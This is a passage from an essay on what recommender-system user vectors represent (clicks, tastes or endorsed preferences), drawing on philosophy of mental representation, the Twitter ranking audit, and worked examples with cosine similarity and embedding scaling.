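If people nearly always clicked what they endorsed, it would hardly matter whether an embedding represented their clicks, tastes or endorsed preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how clicks and endorsed preferences can differ by comparing an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. She may love them and want more, or she may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that she wanted a refill.

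"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" models a user as two decision-makers, system 1, which acts on impulse, and system 2, which thinks ahead. System 2's preferences are close to what this section calls endorsed preferences. The paper treats them as what the person really wants, but this is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

The user watches a stream of clips. While system 2 is interested, each clip is worth v̄ to it on average, and the time the clip takes would be worth W if she spent it on something else. After each clip, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further clips are worth nothing to it. But each clip has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and when that happens the user goes straight to the next clip, whether or not system 2 wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

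System 2 therefore stays interested for 1/(1 − q) clips on average and gains v̄ − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) clips on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected benefit isn't negative.

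Suppose that v̄ is 3 and W is 1 for Ana on both feeds. On a documentary feed, q is 0.8 and p is 0, so she watches five clips on average and her benefit is 2 × 5 = 10. On an outrage feed, q is 0.5 and p is 0.75. She watches an average of two clips she values and three she doesn't, so the average session is again five clips, but her benefit is only 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. A vector trained to forecast average session length would score the two feeds equally for her.

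Now suppose the service makes the outrage feed more moreish. At p = 0.8, the average session is six clips and Ana's benefit is 0. If p rises above 0.8, she stops opening the app, and her average session drops from six clips to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that if the service can change only p, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. The result holds even though the service in their model aims to make people happy, because it can observe only their behaviour.

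Moreish content isn't always bad for people, however. If the clips become more valuable as they become more moreish, with v̄ = 3 + 2p and q still 0.5, Ana's benefit rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 4 at p = 0.75. So her behaviour is a good guide to what she endorses for only some values of p.

The model shows that clicks and endorsed preferences could differ, but we need data to learn how often they do. Some of the best data come from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering.

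In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected, and hid from them, the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets is a good design because it separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's decisions about whom to follow.

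The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the latest tweets, in standard deviations of the ratings for the latest tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For most tweets, people seem to be more like Ben, whose clicks match his wishes, but for political tweets they are more often like Ana.

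Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The ten best-rated tweets were less angry and less hostile than those Twitter had chosen. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own political side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People might not endorse this result on reflection, so even a survey answer may fall short of an endorsed preference.

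The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and answering the same questions about twenty tweets may have tired them. The researchers studied what the ranking showed people and did not examine the vectors inside it. The audit is therefore good evidence that engagement and stated wishes diverge for some content, but it does not show which of the two a user vector represents.

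### Magnets and the causal chain

If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that it also affects neural networks. An inner state that usually responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in a noisy picture, and we can't tell from the correlations alone that the horse is the error. Similarly, Ana's first number rises when an outrage clip attracts her, when she accidentally taps a large thumbnail and when her brother borrows her account.

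The distality problem concerns which link in a causal chain a state represents. When we see a chair across the room, light reflected from the chair forms an image on the retina, and the image affects the brain. We represent the chair and not the image, which is why we walk over and sit down. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent theories based on information alone still put content at the wrong point in such chains.

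Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates the distality problem from a "vertical" one, which is what property a state attributes to an object once we know which object it is about. For example, a toad's brain state might represent a worm as small and elongated, or as food. Choosing between Ana's taste and her click tendency is a distality problem, because they are points on a single chain. Choosing between her taste and her endorsed preference is closer to the vertical problem, because both are states of her mind at about the same distance from the log.

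Appealing to function may leave both problems open. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. Dretske asked whether this is misrepresentation. It is if the internal magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured both functions, because the bacteria find low oxygen by following the magnetic field.

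The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a longer chain. A change in some antelopes' haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them graze on higher ground, which gave them richer pasture and a better chance of survival. Natural selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so we could describe its function by any of them. Similarly, training left Ana's first number at 2 because that value fitted her recorded clicks, which reflected her tendency to click, which depended largely on her taste. Her endorsed preference is easier to exclude, since it could have been the opposite without changing any training step. But we still need a reason to choose one point on the chain from the log to her taste.

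### Which match explains the success

Nicholas Shea holds that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task. He illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power point. One component's activity correlates with the machine's position, and another's with the power point's position. The machine subtracts one from the other and sets its speed by the difference.

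The first component also correlates with the activity of a sensor on the machine's surface. But that correlation explains the machine's success only if we add that the sensor's activity depends on the machine's position. The correlation with position explains the success without that addition, so the component represents position.

By Shea's rule, Ana's vector represents her current tendency to click. The video service's task is to forecast clicks, and this tendency directly explains why its 88% forecast is accurate, because she clicks 88% of the time. The vector also correlates with her past clicks, but that explains the accuracy only if we add that she still clicks as she used to. It correlates with her taste too, but that explains the accuracy only if we add that the current screen turns attraction into clicks at a steady rate.

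Karen Neander, whose theory ties content to what a system was selected to respond to, has a different way of deciding which cause in the chain a state represents. Evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding both to worms and to the light they reflect. But it selected the response to light *because* this was a means of responding to worms, and not the other way round. The toad's visual state therefore represents the worm.

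When the loss is based only on clicks, the service uses log entries to match Ana's click tendency. It does not match her click tendency in order to match her taste, because the loss measures only clicks. If the network instead receives clicks as input but is scored on survey answers during training, clicks become the means, and whatever produces the answers is a candidate for what the embedding represents.

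One difficulty is that Neander's condition can pick out something too far along the causal chain. Schulte, as Garson reports, imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and so catch only the red insects. Neander's condition seems to imply that the toad's visual state represents potassium, although she held that such states represent visible properties. Similarly, if a company used clicks only to find people who would renew their subscriptions, the condition could imply that Ana's number represents her willingness to renew.

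### Several routes to the same state

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, revises the theory to account for distal content. The new version relies on constancy mechanisms, which Tyler Burge had made central to his account of perception. As a tennis ball comes towards us, its image on the retina grows quickly, but the ball seems to stay the same size. The visual system produces the same state from many different images, so the state is about what they have in common, the size of the ball, and not about any one image.

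A recommender can do something similar. Suppose that placing a clip at the bottom of the screen lowers every user's score for it by 1 point, because people notice it less. Ana clicks outrage clips 88% of the time at the top and 73% at the bottom. Her scores, which are the natural logarithms of her odds of clicking, are 2 and 1, and adding back the lost point gives 2 in both cases. A service that makes this correction gets the same first number for her wherever it showed the clips.

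Schulte's theory excludes lists such as "88% at the top or 73% at the bottom" as the number's content, because it requires the content to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the state's normal causes. If several natural candidates remain, he chooses the nearest in the causal chain, so the toad represents redness and not potassium. For Ana, these conditions favour the view that the number represents how strongly outrage clips attract her, rather than a list of click rates or a deeper cause such as a short temper. But the click rates cover only two positions on one screen, so they are weak support for a content as general as taste.

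Garson objects that the rule against lists is ad hoc and prefers Dretske's older solution. A kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound may also learn to detect them by smell. The list of signals that can trigger its snake state is then open-ended, so no fixed list can be that state's content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers still dispute whether this kind of learning solves the problem. Schulte's *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) defends his own proposal against Garson.

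Dretske's version is more useful for recommenders, because Schulte's is meant only for perception. A service might learn about Ana from her clicks, searches and requests to a smart speaker, and later discover that the clips she sends to friends are informative too. If all of these adjusted the same number, and the number got better at predicting each of them, it would become hard to defend the claim that it represented only her clicks.

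### Accepting more than one content

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single answer. Bergman's (2024) *Living with semantic indeterminacy* argues that a theory may acceptably assign several contents to one state, and calls the set of them the state's "indeterminacy profile". Even a crude theory of this kind can rule out some contents. If a thought were about every fact that helped cause it, Bergman's thought that his mother is tall would also be about his Christmas visit to his parents, which prompted the thought, but not about Neil Armstrong's landing on the moon.

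A frog's signal may similarly mean both that there is a speck and that there is an insect. It is a better indicator of specks, but striking makes more sense if there is an insect. If the frog strikes at a pellet, the signal is right about the speck and wrong about the insect. Bergman first defended this view by comparing such signals with vague words like "tall". He now thinks that vagueness is probably something different, so the case for the view depends on how well it accounts for error, information and behaviour.

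The profile of Ana's vector would contain her click tendency and perhaps her taste, since both normally matched the vector when the service forecast accurately. It would not contain her endorsed preference, because her forecasts have always been accurate even though the vector never matched that preference.

Each of the frog's two candidate contents has one advantage over the other, but Ana's click tendency may have both advantages over her taste. Her vector is a better indicator of clicks than of taste. If the company earns money from each click, clicks also best explain what the service does, because they keep it in business as insects keep the frog alive. Leaving it indeterminate whether the vector represents her click tendency or her taste does little harm while the two agree, but when they diverge, an engineer still has to decide whether to correct the vector's mismatch with her clicks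 or with her taste.

### Changing the target and the screen

We can separate the candidates by changing one while holding the others fixed. The table shows what should happen to Ana's first number after retraining, depending on what the number tracks.

| Change | If it tracks clicks on this screen | If it tracks taste | If it tracks endorsed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new screen makes people click fewer outrage clips | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
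| Outrage clips begin to bore Ana, but she clicks them from habit | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |
| Ana decides she wants fewer outrage clips, but clicks as before | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

If the service trains only on clicks and doesn't adjust for the new screen, the results will match the first column of predictions. Ana's number will fall because she clicks less on the new screen, and neither her boredom nor her decision will have any effect.

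Adding survey answers changes the last row if the service keeps separate numbers for them. With four numbers, such as (2, 1, −1, 1), the service can use the first pair to forecast clicks and the second pair to forecast survey answers. Her survey score for the documentary exceeds her score for the outrage clip by 1 − (−1) = 2, so the service forecasts an 88% chance that she will pick the documentary in the survey. Because the two pairs have different functions, it would be a mistake to look for a single content for the whole vector. The second pair is the better candidate for an endorsed preference, at least if her answers stay consistent when the service rewords the question.

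A service could also learn from whether people return after a month. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return reflects what the person wants on reflection. But the signal is coarse, because Ana comes back whether her expected benefit is 10 or 1. The service learns that something is wrong only when she leaves. Real people also open apps from habit. Milli and colleagues mention recommenders that use return visits to infer considered preferences, and others that use passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what people say they want. They add that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so even a service that combines several signals may learn mostly from clicks.

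The hardest test of whether a user vector represents taste is a new interface. Suppose the service replaces its large thumbnails with a plain list of titles, and everyone's score for outrage clips falls by 1. Ana now clicks them 73% of the time and Ben 50%. The engineers keep all the user vectors fixed and estimate a single correction of −1 from other people's clicks. Ana's score becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and Ben's 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly predict both click rates. The difference between Ana and Ben that the vectors captured therefore still holds in the new interface.

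Suppose instead that Ana used to tap large thumbnails by reflex and Ben didn't. Her score falls by 2 and his stays the same, so the average fall is still 1. With the same correction, the service forecasts that Ana will click 73% of the time and Ben 50%, but Ana now clicks 50% of the time and Ben 73%. Ana's number had partly recorded a habit that depended on the old screen.

Success on the new screen should also have the same cause as success on the old one. Shea describes someone who falls ill after eating meat of a particular green and then avoids leaves of that colour. If the colour also goes with a plant toxin, she is right to avoid the leaves, but only by accident. Similarly, if the new screen played outrage clips automatically and logged each one as a click, a forecast of many clicks could come true whatever the user's taste.

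### Whether taste explains the new forecasts

Someone who thinks the vector represents taste can reply that click tendencies themselves need explaining. Ana has never seen the rant against documentary makers, yet the service forecasts a 73% chance that she will click it, and may well be right. Her past clicks on other clips can't directly cause her to click this one. Something stable in Ana must produce both the old clicks and the new one, and the obvious candidate is her taste.

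This reply is correct about the causes, but it doesn't settle what the embedding represents. A click tendency is a disposition, so it already covers clips that Ana has never seen. Its stable cause may be a mixture of attraction, curiosity and reflex, and the forecast for the rant is equally accurate whatever the proportions. Taste helps to explain why Ana has a steady click tendency, and the click tendency explains why the forecast is right. So by Shea's rule, accurate forecasts for new clips on the old screen don't favour taste.

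The reply is much stronger if the company trains the same vectors on phones, televisions and smart speakers, where people's habits differ. A stable taste could then explain why one vector works on all of them, whereas no single click rate could. An engineer who wants to say that the service represents tastes should therefore look for this training history, as well as for success on a type of screen that was not used in training.

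Even this would not extend the content to endorsed preferences, because people with the same clicks on every device would still get the same vector, whatever preferences they endorsed.

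## Comparing the geometry of the vectors with people's tastes and minds

Engineers often describe user vectors as points in a space where similar people lie close together. If so, Ana's vector might represent something about her through its position relative to Ben's and everyone else's, as a dot on a map represents a town partly through its position relative to the other dots. Structural theories of representation start from such relations. They suggest that the arrangement of a million users' vectors might mirror how their tastes compare, a possibility we miss when we examine one vector at a time.

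### What a map shares with the land

Suppose three towns lie along a road that runs from west to east, and a map shows them as three dots. One dot is to the left of another exactly when its town is west of the other town. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a general definition of this match, following Nicholas Shea. Take a set of vehicles with a relation V among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H among them. A structural correspondence exists if some function f assigns each vehicle to a thing so that, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

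V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On the map, V is "is to the left of" and H is "is west of". The two relations can be quite different in kind. If f assigns each vector to its user, V can be "has a larger first number than" and H "clicks outrage clips more often than". Ana's first number is 2 and Ben's is 1, and she clicks these clips 88% of the time, while he clicks them 73% of the time.

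Robert Cummins builds on this idea by arguing that a representation's structure fixes what it is about, while its use fixes only the target to which someone applies it. A visitor who tries to find her way around Paris with an accurate map of Lyon is applying the map to the wrong target. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie stress that the vehicles needn't share any property with the things they represent, since only the patterns of relations have to match. They also require that the system interpret the vehicles.

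Paweł Gładziejewski, who developed the view further with Marcin Miłkowski, sets the most demanding conditions. The structure of the vehicles must match the structure of the target, and this match must guide action. The system must also be able to use the vehicles when the target is absent, and to detect errors. A walker's map meets all four conditions. Its layout matches the hills, and the walker can follow it, plan a route with it at home, and discover that it is wrong when it leads her to the wrong place.

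The standard example from neuroscience is the rat's hippocampus, which has "place cells" that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, although they aren't next to each other in the brain. Researchers have recorded these cells firing before a run in the same order that the rat then visits the places. If the rat chooses its route by comparing the lengths of such sequences, as Shea supposes, it is using relations among cells to work out relations among places it hasn't yet reached.

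### Some mapping always exists

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be given any structure we like. If we know only that *some* relation among the members has a certain structure, we therefore know little beyond how many there are.

Adding a third user, Carla, shows the problem for user vectors. Her vector is (2, 0), and she clicks outrage clips 88% of the time and documentaries 50%. We can take any three mountains of different heights and assign Ben to the tallest, Ana to the next and Carla to the lowest. "Has a larger second number than" then corresponds perfectly to "is taller than". We could match a million users to a million grains of sand in the same way. If vectors represented everything they structurally correspond to, Ana's vector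 would represent a mountain.

The usual reply is that the system must exploit the correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on Shea to split this requirement into two questions, one of which is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, but even if their shades matched something in the world, the match would fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly holds that structural representation requires computations that act directly on the relations.

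The other question is whether the match explains the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between the patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

Artiga describes a test for exploitation that comes from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea. If strengthening the correspondence between the two relations makes the system more likely to succeed, and weakening it makes failure more likely, that is evidence that the system uses the correspondence. If an earthquake swapped the heights of Ana's and Ben's mountains, the video service would forecast clicks as well as before, which suggests that it does not use the correspondence with the heights.

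### Whether a map differs from a detector

Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that structural representations do not meet Ramsey's job-description challenge, even on Gładziejewski's demanding account. According to Facchin, some detectors meet all of that account's conditions. Since detectors fail the challenge, meeting those conditions can't be what makes a state a representation.

A body clock shows how a detector might do this. Its states occur in the same order as the hours and guide when an animal sleeps and feeds. Artiga notes that such a clock can keep time for some days without light, so it works when its target is absent. It may drift, and daylight then corrects it. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that a detector merely passes an effect along will conclude that the conditions describe a causal relay.

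Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argue that structural representations differ from detectors only in degree. We can see why by imagining a series of video services. The simplest stores one flag per user, recording whether she clicks outrage clips more than average. Others store one number per user, two numbers, or several hundred. The flag is clearly a detector, but it is hard to say where in the series detectors become structural representations.

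Artiga replies that the critics use a weak definition of structural representation, on which the correspondence only has to help explain why each vehicle occurs at the right time. Some crickets have a hearing cell that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. If someone injected a substance that changed the ratio to 100, while "on" still went with bats, the cricket would escape as often as before, because it depends on each state separately and doesn't use the relation between them. Similarly, we could explain everything a brightness-detecting cell does with a list that pairs each firing rate with a light level. Neither cell has a structural representation on a definition that requires the system to use the relation itself.

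This stricter definition still admits some very simple mechanisms. Bees learn to connect a colour with nectar, and the strength of the connection should match how reliably the two go together. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, bees that learn to look for pink will do badly once the paint is gone. So the relation matters, although the mechanism may be no more than two connected detectors. Artiga considers further conditions, such as a component that responds to the relation, a variety of mathematical operations, and use when the target is absent. He worries that these additions alone might explain why something is a clear case of representation. They also needn't occur together, so the resulting definition may not pick out a natural category.

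This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to identify real representations by structure alone, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to know which relations her system uses. The video service clearly uses the relation between a user vector and a clip vector. We could replace Ana's (2, 1) with an arbitrary code and a list of her scores for every known clip, as with the brightness cell, but the service has no such list. It computes each score from the two vectors, so swapping Ana's vector with Ben's makes the forecasts worse. It can also use the vector of a clip that neither has seen to forecast whether Ana will click it, even when she isn't using the service. The service therefore uses a correspondence between vectors and the world, even on a strict definition, but the relation in the world is how likely each person is to click each clip.

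### Words, colours and capital cities

Williams asks whether language models trained only on text exploit correspondences with the world outside the text. Researchers have found many such correspondences. In one experiment, models produced similar inner vectors for the names of similar colours, so the arrangement of the vectors partly matched the arrangement of the colours. In another, researchers used a linear probe to extract the dates of events and the locations of places from a model's inner states.

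Williams warns that such a match may be a by-product. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours. A model could exploit a match with those statistics, and its vectors would resemble the space of colours without that resemblance explaining anything.

Some evidence of causal sensitivity suggests that some relations between vectors affect a model's output. Researchers extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" could lead it to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of how the model works.

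Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams holds that what counts as success for a model depends on its training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, naming Warsaw as the capital would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one fine-tuned to give true answers.

Williams therefore proposes an experiment to compare the two candidates. Researchers would adjust a model's vectors to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of which words occur together, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. The two targets should differ for a country like Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. In a similar existing experiment, pushing a model's inner state away from a city's true latitude and longitude made the model worse at naming the city's country.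 But the researchers tested only the match with real geography, and they scored the answers for truth although the models had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that it is still an open empirical question whether such models represent the world in this way.

For user vectors, click statistics take the place of word statistics. The arrangement of the vectors may resemble the arrangement of users' tastes merely because tastes affect clicks. An engineer could adapt Williams's experiment by moving the vectors to better match either people's questionnaire answers or their click rates. But she would first have to specify which arrangement of the vectors she means, because many arrangements produce the same forecasts.

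### Rescaling Ana and Ben

If we multiply every user's first number by 2 and second by 0.5, and every clip's first number by 0.5 and second by 2, Ana becomes (4, 0.5), Ben becomes (2, 1), the outrage clip becomes (0.5, 0) and the documentary becomes (0, 2). Ana's score is still 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 for the outrage clip and 4 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the documentary. Every other user's scores also stay the same, because the user and clip multipliers for each number cancel.

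Rescaling does change the similarity between users. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Before rescaling, the dot product of Ana's and Ben's vectors is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and each vector has a length of √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.80. After rescaling, the dot product is 8.5 and the lengths are √16.25 and √5, so the cosine is 0.94.

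| Multipliers for the users' two numbers | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carla | Ben and Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

In the first two rows, Carla is the user most similar to Ana, but in the last row, Ben is. If an engineer inspects the vectors to see whom Ana resembles, the answer will depend on a choice that doesn't affect any forecast.

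Rescaling can also change how the numbers within one vector compare. With the multipliers 0.5 and 2, Ana's vector becomes (1, 2), so her documentary number is now larger than her outrage number. Her outrage score is still higher than her documentary score, because the outrage clip's vector is now (2, 0) and the documentary's is (0, 0.5).

The dot product of each user with each clip stays the same, and a user who was exactly halfway between two others still is. The point halfway between Ana and Ben is (1.5, 1.5), which becomes (3, 0.75), and that is halfway between their new positions, (4, 0.5) and (2, 1). These relations are real in the sense that the forecasts determine them, at least if the service has enough varied clips. Cosines and distances between users aren't real in this sense, because the forecasts don't determine them.

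The calculation also tests for exploitation. We changed how similar Ana is to Ben and Carla, and the service performed exactly as before, so its scoring does not use that similarity. A "people like you also watched" feature would use it if it looked up the user whose vector has the highest cosine with Ana's. It would then show Ana the clips that Carla watches under one scaling and those that Ben watches under another. The arrangement of users would have a causal role in that feature, and we could measure which scaling leads to more clicks or more satisfied users.

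### How training narrows the choice

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this problem affects a common way of training recommenders. If the penalty on large numbers applies only to the products of user and item vectors, training doesn't favour any particular scaling. In linear models, randomly hiding parts of the input during training amounts to a penalty of this kind. In the extreme case where each vector has as many numbers as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, so that each item resembles only itself. Another makes the similarities between users identical to those in the raw data, so that training has no effect on them.

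They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, so they knew which items were really alike. Different scalings of the same trained model gave very different pictures of the clusters.

If the penalty instead applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the only remaining freedom is to rotate all the vectors together, which doesn't change the cosines. Suppose the service has only Ana, Ben and the two original clips. In the original version, the squares of all the numbers add up to 12. The smallest total that gives the same scores is 8, which is reached when Ana and the outrage clip are both at (1.37, 0.37) and Ben and the documentary are both at (0.37, 1.37). The cosine between Ana and Ben is then 0.50.

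So a separate penalty gives one answer, but that answer isn't necessarily a fact about Ana and Ben. If the service adds the rant against documentary makers and we repeat the calculation, their cosine falls to 0.27, although neither person has changed and their scores for the old clips are the same. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers often have different penalties.

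Penalties also affect the lengths of vectors. *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering* (2025) analyses training in which each step's loss updates only the users and items in that step's data, while the penalty shrinks every vector. The vector of a rarely clicked clip therefore goes through more steps in which it only shrinks, so its length may partly reflect the clip's popularity.

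*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from how engineers train the vectors, not from the cosine. If training keeps every clip vector at length 1, the rescaling above is no longer possible, because it would give the outrage clip a length of 0.5 and the documentary a length of 2. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their angles.

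His proof overlooks some special cases. For example, the clip vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can become (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). These still have length 1, but the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.50. A large and varied catalogue would normally rule out such cases. He sensibly advises comparing vectors only with a measure that suits how they were trained.

Another remedy from Steck and colleagues is to compare users by their predicted scores for every item. For the two original clips, Ana's scores are (2, 1) and Ben's are (1, 2), so the cosine is 0.80 under any scaling. With the rant included, the scores are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, −1), and the cosine is 0.50. This measure still depends on which clips are in the catalogue, but the engineer can see that choice and defend it.

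### Comparing the arrangement with people's answers

An engineer can use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find out whether the arrangement of users mirrors what they want. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that one computes how similar each pair of items in a fixed set is in one space, does the same in another space, and correlates the two sets of similarities. The two spaces needn't share axes or have the same number of dimensions.

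Published correlations vary a lot, and some are tiny. Ramidi and Scharp mention a comparison between word vectors and the brain activity of people listening to stories. The average correlation was about 0.086 for a model whose vectors depended on the surrounding sentence and 0.057 for a model that gave each word a fixed vector.

For the video service, suppose a questionnaire asks people how much they want outrage clips and documentaries, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ana answers 2 and 6, Ben 2 and 7, and Carla 6 and 2. By their answers, Ana and Ben are the most similar pair, followed by Ana and Carla, then Ben and Carla. With the original vectors, Ana and Carla come first and Ana and Ben second, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5 with the questionnaire. With the multipliers 0.5 and 2, the correlation is 1. An engineer could therefore get a perfect match just by choosing a convenient scaling,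 and then report that the vectors mirror people's wishes.

She should therefore choose the measure of similarity before looking at the answers, preferably one based on predicted scores. As with a probe, she should check whether the vectors do better than the raw click rates. With 1,000 users there are 499,500 pairs, but each user appears in 999 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. To see what correlation could arise by chance, she can repeatedly shuffle which questionnaire belongs to which user and rerun the analysis each time.

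The closest evidence from a working recommender concerns politics. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (2026) collected more than 2.5 million friend recommendations that X made to 682 volunteers over a year. It used public information about the system's design to infer where the recommended users lay in X's embedding space, then compared these positions with estimates of the users' political views, on scales calibrated with survey data. Across 26,509 users, their order in the space correlated highly with their estimated political positions.

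An earlier study, *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, trained a recommender on what people shared on Twitter and found that some of its learned dimensions captured users' ideological positions.

These results make it plausible that the arrangement of user vectors can match a real difference between people's minds, even if no engineer intended it. But the study of X didn't survey all 26,509 people about their views. People also tend to follow and share accounts they agree with, so the order of the vectors may match people's political views only because it matches which accounts they follow and share. To separate the two, researchers would need people whose politics don't match their online behaviour, just as Ana's wishes don't match her clicks. A match in order along one line is also much weaker than a match with a whole space of tastes.

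### A space of people and the structure of one mind

Even if the arrangement of users' vectors perfectly matched the arrangement of their tastes, the service wouldn't have a model of anyone's mind. The match would concern differences between people, whereas the structure within a mind consists of relations among one person's own states, such as which wants conflict and which beliefs support which plans.

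Psychologists mostly describe taste by how people differ from one another. Kim, Demetriou and colleagues report that earlier research reduced people's ratings of musical genres to four or five dimensions, which correlated with personality, though the number of dimensions varied between studies. These dimensions needn't correspond to four or five components inside each listener.

The structure across people can even be the opposite of the structure within each person. Suppose a light viewer wants outrage clips and documentaries at an average strength of 2 each, a moderate viewer at 4 each and a heavy viewer at 6 each. On any given evening, each viewer wants one kind a point more than usual and the other a point less. The two averages are then perfectly correlated across people, although within each person one want rises whenever the other falls. A single number for overall appetite would place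 the three people perfectly relative to one another, but it would not show how either want changes from one evening to the next.

When the service combines Ana's vector with the clip vectors, it can rank ten thousand clips for her, and that ranking is something closer to a structure within her. But everyone shares the same clip vectors, so the service assumes the same relations between clips for every user. The rant's vector is (1, −1), so anyone's score for it is their outrage score minus their documentary score. For Ana that is 2 − 1 = 1, or a 73% chance of a click. Suppose the rant's presenter is her old teacher, and she would click it 95% of the time. That requires a score of about 2.9, and no two-number vector can give her that score while keeping the other two right. Longer vectors would help only if training also gave the rant a vector that sets it apart in the right way, and other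 users' clicks won't do that when few of them share Ana's reason for clicking.

Vectors for survey questions can resemble the structure of a mind more closely than vectors for people do. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) compares the arrangement of vectors for questionnaire items about values with the dimensions that psychologists find in people's answers, and reports that the vectors recover those dimensions about as well as human data do. Each vector stands for something a person might value, so relations between vectors could mirror relations between values. But if the dimensions come from how answers vary across many people, they could differ from how any one person's values fit together.

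To show that a recommender mirrors the structure of Ana's mind, an engineer would need to find several internal states for Ana in the system, and a relation among them that the system uses. For the clip falsely labelled "documentary", one state might track what she wants and another what she believes the clip to be. If the engineer changed only the belief state, the system's forecasts of her clicks and early exits should change as her behaviour would if she learned what the clip was. The engineer could not run this experiment on the vector (2, 1), because it mixes what she wants with what she believes.

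## Networks that act on people

ToMnet, a network from the AI company DeepMind, has separate internal states, unlike a recommender that represents each user with a single vector. One of ToMnet's vectors represents what an individual is generally like, and another represents the individual's current state. It only predicts the moves of artificial agents in a small maze, so it doesn't act on anyone. But in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues saw it as a step towards machines that cooperate with other agents and deal with people.

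### Predicting agents in a maze

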